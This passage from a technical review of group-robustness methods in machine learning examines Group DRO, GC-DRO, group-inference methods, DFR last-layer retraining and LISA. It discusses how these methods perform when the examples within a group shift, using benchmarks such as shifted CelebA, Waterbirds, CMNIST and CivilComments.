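The design also mixes shift within groups with shift in group proportions, because Konti and colleagues fixed the education mix of the whole dataset, not of each group. Doubling the weight of graduates, for example, doubles it in all six groups, but it also makes groups with many graduates more common. These tend to be the high-income groups, since education goes with income. Measuring accuracy separately for each group avoids most of the confusion, because these accuracies don't depend on group proportions. But every group's education mix still changes, and by a different amount,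 so one can't compare a changed group with unchanged ones, as one can in the other four sets.

### Earlier designs

BREEDS, a benchmark from 2020, tested models on unseen kinds of examples before these sets were built. It uses a hierarchy of word meanings to combine ImageNet categories into broader classes, then puts different subclasses of each class in the training and test sets. If "dog" were a class, for example, the training set might contain terriers and the test set spaniels. One of its datasets, Living17, has 17 classes, and Yang and colleagues count 39,780 training images and 1,700 test images in it.

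BREEDS changes every class and involves no spurious attribute. A classifier has to generalise from some kinds of dog to others, but it doesn't also have to ignore a misleading background. Shifted Waterbirds combines both problems in one small group, but generalising to new kinds of bird is easier because the birds missing from that group in training appear elsewhere in the training set.

Yang and colleagues included Living17 in SubpopBench, their comparison of 20 training methods on 12 datasets. They use the term attribute generalisation for cases in which some values of an attribute never occur in training but do occur at test. In their notation, the probability of such a value a, given the label y and the features that really belong to the label, is zero in training and positive at test:

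P_train(a | y, x_core) = 0, P_test(a | y, x_core) > 0

SubpopBench includes attribute generalisation as a kind of subpopulation shift, in which a group's proportion rises from zero. Shifted CelebA fits this definition if glasses are recorded as an attribute, since its training set has no blond men with glasses. In SubpopBench, rebalancing the data gave substantial gains against spurious correlations but no improvement over ERM on the datasets that required attribute generalisation.

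FMoW-WILDS has a more natural shift. It consists of satellite images of 62 types of building or land use, grouped by world region. Africa has 1,582 training images, about 2% of the total, compared with 34,816 for Europe. The test images are several years newer than the training images, so the images within each region can shift because of new construction, different cameras or a different mix of land uses.

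This is closer to what happens to a classifier in practice than moving photographs between folders is. But the groups don't include the label, so the frequencies of the 62 types can change along with their appearance, and nobody controls which of these changes occurs. If accuracy in Africa falls, the dataset alone isn't enough to tell whether the cause was an unfamiliar kind of building or more examples of a difficult type.

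### How realistic is complete replacement?

Jo and colleagues argue that their sets reflect real situations, in which a small group may contain different examples at test time. This is plausible for the direction of the change, but less so for its size. If 6.5% of blond men wear glasses, the chance that a random sample of 1,387 blond men includes no one with glasses is less than one in 10⁴⁰. A group of 56 birds could easily lack a very rare subtype by chance, but a group of 1,387 men would lack glasses only if something systematic excluded them, such as a rule for taking passport photographs.

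A test group that contains only one subtype is unusual too. The earlier search for untreated collapsed lungs comes fairly close, but that classifier's training data included some untreated patients. In their image sets, Jo and colleagues remove a subtype completely from training and then test only on that subtype, which is harsher.

The extreme test group is still useful because it measures accuracy on the missing subtype directly. Combined with accuracy on the other subtype, this gives the accuracy for any mix of the two. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of blond men without glasses and 60% of those with glasses. At the natural mix, where 6.6% wear glasses, its accuracy would be about 88%. A 30-point drop on the shifted test would therefore correspond to a 2-point drop at the natural mix.

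The same interpolation does not work on the training side. Putting back even a few blond men with glasses would break the perfect link between glasses and non-blond hair, and a method that upweights blond men would upweight these few too, so the classifier might change considerably. Results from a training set with no examples of a subtype are therefore weak evidence about a training set with ten or twenty, which is probably the more common situation.

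The choice of datasets also affects how serious the problem looks. Shen and colleagues left out Waterbirds for three reasons: it has known labelling errors, its training set is very small, and existing methods already do well on it with or without within-group shift. The first two are good reasons to distrust small differences between methods. The third is more questionable, because finding that a shift does little harm is itself a result. If researchers drop the datasets on which existing methods do well and keep those on which they fail, within-group shift will look more damaging than it usually is. Waterbirds may well be easier because seabirds appear in its training set only with the correct label, whereas glasses in CelebA appear with both hair colours and rotated digits do not appear in training at all.

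## Group DRO: what its guarantee covers

Group DRO trains a network to minimise its loss on the worst group. Many later methods use it as their final step and share its limits. Those limits follow from its objective, which determines the test distributions it protects against.

### The objective and its weighted form

Let R_g(θ) be the expected loss on group g of a model with parameters θ. Group DRO solves

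min over θ of max over g of R_g(θ)

A maximum is awkward for gradient-based training, because it depends on one group at a time and can jump from one group to another. Sagawa and colleagues therefore worked with an equivalent form that has a weight q_g for each group:

min over θ of max over q of Σ q_g R_g(θ), with every q_g ≥ 0 and Σ q_g = 1

The set of all such weight vectors is called the simplex. The two forms have the same value because the worst choice of weights puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. If four groups have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.5, equal weights give an average loss of 0.525, and the worst choice gives 1.5.

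The training loop adjusts the weights and the network in turn:

1. Pick a group g at random, with the same probability for each group, and then a training example from it. Compute the loss ℓ on that example.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η ℓ), where η is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Change the parameters by a small step that lowers ℓ, with the size of the step multiplied by q_g.

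Suppose η is 0.01, one group has a loss of 2.0 at every draw, and the other three have a loss of 0.1. After 100 draws from each group, the hard group's weight has grown by a factor of 7.4 and the others' by a factor of 1.1, before normalization. If all four started at 25%, the hard group ends up with 69% of the normalized weight and the others with about 10% each. If the hard group's loss later falls below the others', its share shrinks again.

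An earlier algorithm put the weight at each step on the group with the worst average loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They proved that the error of their gradual version after T steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, so four times as many steps halve the bound. The proof requires a convex loss, which a linear classifier can have but a deep network does not, so the evidence that the gradual version works for deep networks comes from experiments.

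A simpler alternative is to fix the weights in advance and sample every group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues found this slightly worse on Waterbirds (88.0% on the worst group, against 91.4% for Group DRO) and CelebA (83.3% against 88.9%). On MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another and negation words are the spurious attribute, equal sampling scored 64.8%, below both ERM (66.4%) and Group DRO (77.7%). Fixed weights can't adapt to some groups being harder to fit than others.

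### Regularisation and small groups

The Group DRO objective may have little effect on a network that can fit every training example, because such a network can bring the loss close to zero in all groups at once, which minimises both the average and the worst-group loss. With standard settings on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues' ERM and Group DRO networks both classified nearly all training images correctly, and both had 41.1% accuracy on the worst test group. On Waterbirds, Group DRO did better than ERM under standard settings, with worst-group accuracy of 76.9% against 60.0%.

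The remedy was much stronger regularisation, meaning anything that stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly. For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues made the penalty on the squared size of the parameters a thousand times stronger than usual. The network then had to make some training errors, and the objective determined which groups they fell in. ERM did poorly on the rare group, with 40.4% training accuracy and 37.8% test accuracy. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 93.4% on the training set and 86.7% on the test set. Stopping training early had a similar effect, with worst-group test accuracy of 88.3% for Group DRO and 25.0% for ERM.

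Small groups still generalised worse. In the regularised Group DRO network for Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term that depends on the number n_g of training examples in each group:

min over θ of max over g of [average training loss on g + C/√n_g]

The developer chooses the constant C. The best value for Waterbirds was 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training then has to bring the small group's loss about 0.23 below the large group's before the two count as equal. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points.

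The adjustment depends only on a group's size, not on which examples the group contains, although it resembles an allowance for within-group shift because it is larger for smaller groups. In Shifted CelebA, the training group of blond men grew slightly but lost everyone with glasses, so its adjustment shrank even though the sample had become less representative.

Developers usually choose the penalty, the stopping point and C by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which is difficult when that set has few minority examples. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several correction methods, including Group DRO, on small and strongly biased image datasets. They concluded that having so few minority examples made tuning and model selection unreliable.

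### Every mixture of the groups, and nothing else

The ambiguity set of a robust method is the collection of test distributions against which it minimises the worst loss. For Group DRO it contains every mixture Σ q_g P_g of the training groups. As with worst-group accuracy, a limit L on the expected loss of every group is also a limit on the loss of every mixture, even a test set made up entirely of waterbirds on land. (L here is the loss on new examples from the group, which can be well above the training loss, as the 15.4-point gap shows.)

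The limit no longer applies once a group's distribution changes from P_g to Q_g, because the objective contains no term for the loss on Q_g. For example, one classifier for Shifted CelebA might judge only hair colour, while a second does the same but answers "not blond" for every man with glasses. All men with glasses in the training set are non-blond, so the second classifier is at least as accurate as the first on every training group. Group DRO's objective therefore doesn't favour the first classifier, and may favour the second. Yet the second would misclassify every blond man in the shifted test set, even if it were 95% accurate on all four training groups.

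Allowing more extreme proportions does not solve this problem. Jo and colleagues mention a 2021 method that extends the ambiguity set to affine combinations of the groups, in which some weights can be negative. The method still assumes that the distribution inside each group is fixed.

A low group error limits a subtype's error only if the subtype occurs in training, and even then the limit is often loose. If the subtype makes up a share s of the group and the group's error rate is e, the subtype's error rate is at most e/s. With a group error of 10%, a subtype that makes up half the group can have an error of at most 20%, while one that makes up a tenth can have an error of 100%.

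### Reweighting inside groups

Zhou and colleagues extended group DRO with group-conditional DRO (GC-DRO), which also lets the weights vary inside each group. Each example in a group of n normally has a weight of 1/n within the group. GC-DRO allows this to rise to 1/(βn), where β is between 0 and 1. At β = 0.1, the value used for CelebA with badly chosen groups, a subtype that makes up 5% of a group could get up to half of the group's weight.

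The algorithm updates the group weights at every step. Less often, usually once per pass through the data, it sorts the examples in each group by loss and raises the weights of those with the highest loss. It raises the weights of a smaller fraction of examples in larger groups. The subtypes don't need labels, as long as the network does badly on them.

To test the method, Zhou and colleagues divided the CelebA training images into two groups instead of the usual four combinations of hair color and gender. In the first group, every man had dark hair. In the second, every woman had dark hair, and all 1,387 blond men were included, making up under 3% of the group's images. The worst-group accuracies below are for the usual four groups in the test set.

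| Training method | Usual four groups in training | Two mixed groups in training |
|---|---|---|
| ERM (uses no groups) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Group DRO | 86.1% | 42.9% |
| GC-DRO | Similar to Group DRO or slightly better | 82.9% |

GC-DRO recovered most of what Group DRO lost through the bad grouping. Supplementary experiments by Sagawa and colleagues had suggested that Group DRO could work with imperfect groups. Both results can hold if the kind of imperfection matters, and Zhou and colleagues chose their groups to conflict. In a more realistic test, they used automatic clustering to group tweets. GC-DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than ERM (45.1% against 34.3%) but lower average accuracy (70.7% against 79.7%).

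In the CelebA experiment, the neglected subtype was rare within its group but present. GC-DRO can't help when a subtype is absent, because its upper limit on a subtype's weight is a multiple of the training frequency, which is then zero. In Shifted CelebA, it could put more weight on blond men in hats or in poor light, but the training set has no blond men with glasses. It could also put more weight on blond women with glasses, which might weaken a general link between glasses and dark hair, but the rule that men with glasses are never blond would still be correct on every training image.

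This is a deduction from the method's definition, since neither Jo and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues tested GC-DRO on their shifted sets. The digits would also be a bad case for GC-DRO because a quarter of their labels are deliberately wrong, and a network that reads digits correctly has its highest losses on those images. GC-DRO would therefore put extra weight on the mislabelled examples.

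### Group DRO on the shifted sets

The table gives worst-group accuracy. The original scores are from Jo and colleagues, and the one for Waterbirds uses corrected labels.

| Dataset | Group DRO, original | Group DRO, shifted (Jo and colleagues) | Group DRO, shifted (Shen and colleagues) | ERM, shifted (Shen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 89.3% | 59.8% | 59.2% | 25.0% |
| CMNIST | 73.1% | 65.9% | 71.3% | 1.6% |
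| Waterbirds | 94.1% | 91.7% | – | – |
| CivilComments | – | – | 34.8% | 36.8% |

The loss of about 30 points on CelebA is the clearest failure. Two research teams measured nearly the same score, equivalent to classifying about 69 of the 116 blond men with glasses correctly. Average accuracy barely changed, from 92.6% to 92.4% in Jo and colleagues' experiments, because blond men account for less than 1% of it.

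Group DRO still outperformed ERM by 34 points on Shifted CelebA. The gap on the original CelebA was 42 points in Jo and colleagues' results, so most of the advantage remained after the shift. A plausible explanation is that Group DRO still weakened the link between gender and hair colour but did nothing about glasses. The comparison is slightly uneven because Shen and colleagues ran ERM in a separate experiment with fewer group labels for tuning, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

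On CMNIST, the drop in Jo and colleagues' version is hard to interpret because the score of 65.9% has a standard deviation of 8.2 points over three runs, which is larger than the drop. Shen and colleagues' 71.3%, from the version with rotated validation images, is close to the ceiling of about 75% that the wrong labels impose. ERM scored 1.6% because it relied almost entirely on colour, and breaking that reliance raised the score by far more than any loss from the rotation.

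The 2.4-point loss on Waterbirds fits the earlier observation that the training set still contains seabirds in front of water. A group's composition can change considerably without hurting performance much if the network has learned the missing subtype from other groups.

CivilComments is the only dataset where Group DRO had no measurable benefit. Group DRO scored 2 points below ERM, but the standard deviations are 6.0 and 4.6 points, so this is no evidence that it did worse. Shen and colleagues did not run the methods on the unshifted comments, so the size of the drop is unknown. Still, a failure here is expected, because balancing the groups makes a mention of both black and white people a stronger sign of a harmless comment. The validation set probably contained toxic comments that mention both, but using it to choose among trained models was not enough to prevent the failure.

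However, Group DRO does not always score low outside its guarantee. Shen and colleagues also trained a variant that uses the validation data to fit the representation and a parameter controlling how uneven the group weights may become. This variant does not account for changes within groups, yet it scored 77.0% on Shifted CelebA, where even the validation set has no blond men with glasses. So part of the 30-point loss seems to come from how Group DRO was trained and tuned, not only from its ambiguity set.

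### Methods that infer the groups

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which is often expensive or impossible to get. Several methods therefore estimate the groups and then train robustly on the estimates:

- SSA trains a network to predict the spurious attribute from a few labelled examples, assigns each remaining example to a group, and runs Group DRO.
- XRM needs no attribute labels. It trains two networks on separate parts of the training set and looks for examples that the network not trained on them misclassifies with confidence. It uses these mistakes to form groups for Group DRO.
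- GIC compares the training set with a reference set that has different group proportions, and looks for an attribute whose link to the label differs between them.
- AGRO learns the group assignments together with the classifier, choosing assignments that make the robust training problem harder.

Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, proposed a fifth method, PG-DRO, which replaces definite group labels with probabilities. A picture of a landbird in a marsh might count 70% towards "landbird on water" and 30% towards "landbird on land". If p_ig is the probability that example i belongs to group g, the loss of the group is

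Σ p_ig ℓ_i / Σ p_ig + C/√(Σ p_ig)

with sums over all training examples i. The method then minimises the largest of these group losses. With definite labels, every p_ig is 0 or 1 and the formula becomes Group DRO's adjusted loss.

On the original CelebA, such methods can match Group DRO without its full set of labels. Ghosal and Li report 90.0% for PG-DRO, 89.8% for SSA and 88.7% for Group DRO, and Jo and colleagues list 89.4% for GIC. Shen and colleagues' worst-group accuracies on the shifted sets are much lower for CelebA:

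| Method | Shifted CelebA | Shifted CivilComments | Shifted CMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.0% | 36.8% | 1.6% |
| AGRO | 22.1% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
| GIC | 47.1% | 54.2% | 25.7% |
| XRM | 51.4% | 25.9% | 68.8% |
| SSA | 58.6% | 27.4% | 70.0% |
| PG-DRO | 66.7% | 16.1% | 64.3% |
| Group DRO with true groups | 59.2% | 34.8% | 71.3% |

A shortage of labels probably doesn't explain the drop on CelebA. Shen and colleagues used group labels for 15% of the validation images, which they split between training the attribute predictor and tuning. Ghosal and Li had reached 89.4% on the original dataset with labels for only 5%.

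The more likely reason is that better groups cannot supply missing examples. Perfect inference would recover the true groups, and Group DRO scored only 59.2% with those. Even if an inference method identified glasses as a second attribute, it would have no examples of blond men with glasses to group.

PG-DRO's score of 66.7% is an example of inferred groups doing better than true ones in a particular experiment. Soft group membership may have helped, or the tuning may have suited it. PG-DRO had no such advantage on CivilComments, where it scored lowest of all and only GIC clearly beat ERM. GIC may have benefited from comparing the training set with other data. If the reference set came from the validation comments, double mentions would have had a different link to toxicity there than in the training set, which is the kind of difference GIC looks for.

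### A group missing from the list

A related problem arises when a group is in the training data but not in the list of groups that Group DRO optimises. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied this with artificial data in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*. Each example had two spurious features and five that determined its label, apart from some noise. In the known groups, one spurious feature rose with the label and the other fell. In the unknown group, this pattern was reversed. The researchers trained linear classifiers on all the data, but Group DRO gave the unknown group a weight of zero.

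With one known group of 1,000 examples and an unknown group of 300, ERM scored 85.1% on the unknown group and Group DRO scored 44.8%, which is worse than guessing. Group DRO did worse on average in all twelve settings in the published table, by 6.0 to 40.3 points, though the smallest difference was within the variation between runs. ERM had the advantage of learning from every example, including those in the unknown group.

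Gourabathina and colleagues also proved that any division of the data into two or more groups contains at least one group whose omission has one of two consequences. Either ERM's solution is already optimal for the remaining groups, so Group DRO offers no improvement there, or some optimal Group DRO solution has a higher loss than ERM on the omitted group. Group DRO can therefore harm an omitted group, but the theorem doesn't imply that it harms every one.

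The artificial experiment is an unusually hard case, because the groups conflict directly and the unknown group has no weight. In practice, an unrecorded subtype usually belongs to a known group and shares its weight. Gourabathina and colleagues' results on real data are more favourable to Group DRO. When they defined the groups in CivilComments by toxicity and mentions of black people, then tested on eight identities, Group DRO scored 66.7% on the worst group, against 48.0% for ERM. With groups based on mentions of LGBTQ people or Muslims, it scored about 63%. Every training comment in these tests belonged to a known group, so Group DRO never excluded the other identities from training.

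## DFR: retraining the last layer on a few examples

Group DRO reweights the groups while training a whole network, whereas deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains the network in the ordinary way and then replaces only its last layer. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) calls this kind of retraining the state-of-the-art approach to group robustness in various settings. But DFR fits the new layer to a small sample from each group, so it can fail if that sample misrepresents the group.

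### The procedure

Kirichenko and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Train a network by ERM on the whole training set, without balancing the groups.
2. Remove the last layer and freeze the rest. Pass the retraining examples through the frozen network and save their representations. In ResNet-50, the usual image network, each representation has 2,048 features.
3. Keep every example from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
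4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the features of this balanced sample.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random draws, and average the weights.

For two classes, a logistic regression turns the features z into a score w·z + b, and the score into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−score)). With labels written as y = 1 or y = −1, step 4 solves

min over w and b of (1/m) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b))) + λ Σ |w_j|

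where m is the size of the balanced sample. The last term, an ℓ1 penalty, makes large weights costly and sets many weights to exactly zero. The developer chooses its strength λ by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

The penalty matters because there are often more features than examples. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted 2,048 weights to about 500 validation images. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% with the penalty and 87.7% without it. Averaging helped most on CelebA, where a single fit scored 85% and the average of three scored 88.6%.

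Freezing the other layers matters even more with so little data. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds sample, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%.

### Why a new last layer can be enough

DFR relies on the finding, described earlier for Waterbirds, that ERM networks often encode the right features but weight them badly. Kirichenko and colleagues also found this on a five-class set of coloured digits, where ERM got every test image in the worst group wrong. Colour matched the label in 99.5% of the training images. Training a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy to 80.4%, because the frozen network had encoded the shapes of the digits even though its original last layer made almost no use of them.

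Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why retraining sometimes seemed to help even on unbalanced data. Their measurements did not support their first hypothesis, that ERM squeezes each class's training examples, but not new examples, towards a single point in the representation. They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the original training data and the retraining data. Retraining tended to beat ERM only if the retraining data were better balanced.

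DFR's benefit therefore seems to come mainly from the group proportions in the retraining sample. This explains why DFR works against between-group shift, but gives no reason to expect it to help when the examples within a group change.

### Training data or validation data

DFR has two main versions. DFR-Tr takes the balanced sample from the training set, while the other takes it from the validation set. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried a variant of DFR-Tr that leaves the minority groups out of step 1 and uses them only for the last layer. The table gives the worst-group accuracies of these methods on the original datasets.

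| Dataset | ERM | DFR-Tr | DFR-Tr, minority groups left out of step 1 | DFR with validation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 90.2% | 89.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 80.7% | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 71.5% | 73.0% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 58.0% | 66.5% | 70.1% |

On CelebA, DFR-Tr did better when the network had been trained without any images of blond men before its last layer was replaced. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that a network produces different features for minority examples it has already fitted than for new ones from the same group. The last layer is therefore trained on one distribution of features and applied to another. DFR-Tr thus creates a within-group shift in the representation, even if the kind of images in the group hasn't changed.

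The choice of version also matters when the validation data resemble the test data. For example, Shen et al.'s validation set for the coloured digits includes sideways digits. The validation version of DFR could train its last layer on them, so its score would no longer measure how well it performs under an unseen change. Shen et al. and Jo et al. both used DFR-Tr to keep the comparison with other methods fair.

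But Kirichenko and colleagues recommend the validation version for practical use, so the published scores on the shifted sets are for the weaker version. A developer who can collect a small, recent sample of every group could retrain the last layer in minutes. Retraining on the validation set would not have helped with the glasses in Shifted CelebA, because that set has no blond men with glasses either.

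### A sample limited by the smallest group

Balancing limits the sample to the number of groups times the size of the smallest one. The smallest of the four groups in Waterbirds is waterbirds on land, with 56 images, so DFR-Tr fits each last layer to 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 training images. The ten random draws bring in different landbirds, but every draw contains the same 56 waterbirds on land. Averaging the ten fits therefore can't remove the peculiarities of that group, for example if most of the 56 birds happen to be ducks.

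Kirichenko and colleagues consider it important to discard examples rather than keep them all and give the rare ones more weight, because earlier work had found that sampling rare groups more often did not make classifiers robust. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, reach a different conclusion for last layers with fewer features than examples. They model two classes as round clouds of points and calculate the error on the worse class.

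Suppose there are five examples per feature, the minority class makes up 20% of the data, and each cloud's centre is two standard deviations from the midpoint between them. By their formulas, the worst-class error is about 9.1% if the majority is cut down to the minority's size, and about 5.5% if all the data are kept and each minority example is weighted seven times as heavily. With unlimited data, it would be 2.3%. The usual weight would be four, the ratio of the class sizes, but the best weight is larger when data are scarce.

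These figures don't apply directly to DFR-Tr on Waterbirds, where there are about nine features per example. Weighting recovers information from the majority, but it puts even more weight on the same few minority examples, so it doesn't solve the problem of an unrepresentative minority sample.

Wrong group labels can also change what the sample contains. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, analyse data with two small groups of equal size. Suppose each small group makes up 2% of the data, and annotators record the wrong attribute 5% of the time. Then 4.3% of the data carry each small group's label, but only 1.9% carry it correctly. More than half of the examples with that label come from a large group. After balancing by the recorded labels, each small group makes up about 11% of the sample instead of 25%.

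### Features that the network lacks

The last layer's only input is the representation, so retraining it can make better use of existing features but can't add one that the frozen layers don't compute.

Kirichenko and colleagues found such a limit with images that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. The label depended on the vehicle, but the digit predicted it perfectly in training. A new last layer could then identify the vehicle only about as well as one added to a network trained on the digits alone, which scored 61.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. On Waterbirds, the validation version of DFR scored 92.9% with a pretrained network but 53.9% without pretraining.

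The DFR experiments on ImageNet come closer to within-group shift, because the classes stay the same while the images' appearance changes. One experiment compared an ordinary ImageNet network, with only its last layer retrained on normal images and copies with altered textures, to a whole network trained on the same two sets.

| Test images | Ordinary network | New last layer | Whole network trained on both sets |
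|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C) | 39.8% | 40.7% | 45.7% |
| Artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) | 23.8% | 27.2% | 27.6% |

For renditions, retraining the last layer achieved most of the improvement, so the ordinary network seems to have already learned many of the useful features. For corrupted photographs, it achieved less than a sixth. How well DFR works when the distribution changes within a group therefore depends on what the network learned before it was frozen.

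Adding new kinds of examples can get around this limit. In the comparison by Delzer and Bender, methods that use explanations of a network's decisions generally did better than DFR and Group DRO. The most consistent of them, counterfactual knowledge distillation, adds edited images to the training set, so the network can learn from combinations that the original data lack.

### A weight that blond men never test

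DFR can also fail when the representation contains everything it needs. Suppose a hair-colour classifier has two features, h for blond hair and e for glasses, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. Its score for "blond" is

3h − 2e − 1

| Person | Score | Probability of "blond" |
|---|---|---|
| Blond, no glasses | 2 | 88% |
| Blond, with glasses | 0 | 50% |
| Not blond, no glasses | −1 | 27% |
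| Not blond, with glasses | −3 | 5% |

If no blond man in the retraining sample wears glasses, they all have e = 0 and a score of 2. Their score would still be 2 if the weight on glasses were 0 or +5. In logistic regression, an example pushes on a feature's weight in proportion to the value of that feature, so these men have no direct influence on the weight of e. The other groups determine it. (DFR rescales the features first, so the constant value would not be exactly zero, but a constant only moves all the blond men's scores together, and b can offset it.)

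At test time, a blond man with glasses has a score of 0, which is on the decision boundary. A slightly darker photograph that lowers h to 0.9 would bring his score to −0.3, and the classifier would label him "not blond". If he weren't wearing glasses, the same darker photograph would still give an 85% probability of "blond".

Balancing the groups does not prevent a negative weight on glasses, because glasses remain a clue to non-blond hair, as in the earlier calculation for the men in CelebA. Blond women with glasses weaken the clue but do not remove it. If glasses are worn by 65 of every 1,000 non-blond men, no blond men, and 20 of every 1,000 women of either hair color, 81% of the people with glasses in a balanced sample are non-blond.

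How negative the weight on glasses becomes depends on how reliably h identifies hair colour. If h were reliable, glasses would add little to the fit, and the ℓ1 penalty would tend to set their weight to zero. Glasses add most when poor lighting or an unusual shade makes hair colour hard to judge. The penalty therefore offers some protection, but it works the same way for a missing subtype as for any other gap in the sample.

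### DFR-Tr on the shifted sets

The table shows worst-group accuracy for DFR-Tr, with standard deviations over three runs for the shifted sets.

| Dataset | Original | Shifted (Jo and colleagues) | Shifted (Shen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | 59.8% | 28.0% ± 4.9 | 62.9% ± 8.3 |
| CelebA | 80.7% | 50.3% ± 3.5 | 65.5% ± 4.8 |
| Waterbirds | 90.2% | 89.2% ± 1.5 | – |
| CivilComments | – | – | 40.8% ± 2.7 |

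For the original datasets, Jo and colleagues measured DFR-Tr's CMNIST score themselves but took its CelebA and Waterbirds scores from Kirichenko and colleagues. Part of the 30-point fall on CelebA could therefore come from differences between the two implementations. The one-point fall on Waterbirds may understate the effect of the shift, because Jo and colleagues corrected some labels in the shifted version. The same correction raised Group DRO's score on the original dataset from 90.6% to 94.1%, so it might also have raised DFR-Tr's original score.

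The CMNIST comparison is cleaner, and the sideways digits seem to explain all of the fall in average accuracy, from 62.1% to 47.8%. They make up 45% of the test images, so a 32-point loss on them alone would lower the average by about 14 points, which matches the fall. But DFR-Tr was weak on this dataset even without rotation, at 15 points below the ceiling of about 75% set by the wrong labels. Colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so ERM probably gave the frozen network only a rough representation of shape.

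Shen and colleagues' 62.9% on the shifted digits is much higher, perhaps partly because their validation set also contains sideways digits. DFR-Tr normally uses validation data to choose the penalty and the relative weight of the two labels, though it doesn't fit its last layer to that data. Shifted validation examples can't explain the 15-point difference on CelebA, where the validation set has no blond men with glasses.

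A more likely explanation for CelebA is how the two studies used the training data. Shen and colleagues trained the network on 80% of the training set and took the balanced sample from the other 20%. Jo and colleagues used the training set for both stages and mention no such split. Reusing examples would cause the mismatch in features that Kirichenko and colleagues described, which led to a drop of about 8 points on the original CelebA. If Shen and colleagues split the data at random, they had only about 290 blond men available for retraining the last layer, so using examples the network had not trained on seems to have mattered more than having a larger number of examples.

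DFR-Tr and Group DRO also rank differently in the two studies. On CelebA, DFR-Tr was about 10 points below Group DRO in Jo and colleagues' experiments but 6 points above it in Shen and colleagues'. That 6-point lead is about seven of the 116 test pictures, and it is not much larger than the variation between runs. DFR-Tr also led Group DRO by 6 points on CivilComments, but it was only 4 points above ERM there, which is within the variation between runs. These results give little reason to prefer either method under within-group shift.

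Neither study tested whether a poor sample, missing features or a badly set weight caused the losses. Waterbirds probably had the smallest balanced sample and lost the least, so a small sample alone doesn't explain the losses. Missing features are a plausible cause of the losses on sideways digits, since no group has any in training. For CelebA, the weight on glasses seems the better explanation, because glasses hardly hide a man's hair. One could check this by retraining the last layer with half of the blond men with glasses and testing it on the other half. High accuracy would mean that the frozen features were good enough and the weights caused the losses.

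## LISA and progressive data expansion: changing the training examples

Group DRO and DFR reweight or select training examples without changing them. LISA replaces the examples with blends, so a network can train on combinations that no single photograph contains. Progressive data expansion (PDE) leaves the photographs unchanged but controls when each one enters training. Both methods do about as well as Group DRO on the original CelebA, and both lose around 30 points or more on the shifted version.

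### Blending pairs of examples

LISA takes two training examples, i and j, and blends their inputs and their labels in the same proportions:

x = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

y = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Yao and colleagues drew λ at random from the Beta(2, 2) distribution, which lies between 0 and 1, is symmetric around 0.5 and favours fairly even blends. An older method, mixup, blends random pairs in this way. LISA restricts the pairs to two kinds:

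- Same label, different attribute. With λ = 0.7, a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land give a picture whose background is 70% water and 30% land. The label is still fully "waterbird".
- Same attribute, different label. With λ = 0.6, a waterbird on land and a landbird on land give a picture whose background is all land. The label is 60% "waterbird" and 40% "landbird".

At each training step, LISA uses the first kind of pair with probability p_sel and the second kind otherwise. Yao and colleagues set p_sel to 0.5 for the three image datasets and to 1 for CivilComments.

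Both kinds of pair break the link between background and label. In a same-label pair, one picture has water and the other land, so the share of water is λ or 1 − λ. Because the distribution of λ is symmetric, that share has the same distribution for waterbirds and landbirds, so it doesn't help predict the label. In a same-attribute pair, the "waterbird" share of the label is λ or 1 − λ, again with the same distribution on land and on water.

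The blending step varies by dataset. Yao and colleagues overlaid whole pictures for the digits and birds. For CelebA they used CutMix, which pastes a patch from one picture into another and blends the labels in proportion to the area each picture covers. For text, where averaging words makes no sense, they blended the representations that a pretrained language model computes.

### How much of the gain is rebalancing

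Choosing pairs this way also changes how often each group appears. If the first picture in each pair is a random Waterbirds training image and both kinds of pair are equally common, the share of training weight on waterbirds on land rises from 1.2% to about 24%. LISA therefore puts nearly as much weight on the same 56 pictures as group balancing does.

Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023), in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, tested whether this side effect explains the results. They selected pairs by various rules but trained on the two examples separately instead of blending them. On Waterbirds, the rules ranked in much the same order with and without blending. The best rule with blending did no better than sampling all four groups equally often, so they attribute its whole gain to resampling. On a set of yearbook portraits, however, blending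 pairs from the same class helped, even though selecting pairs this way does not rebalance the data.

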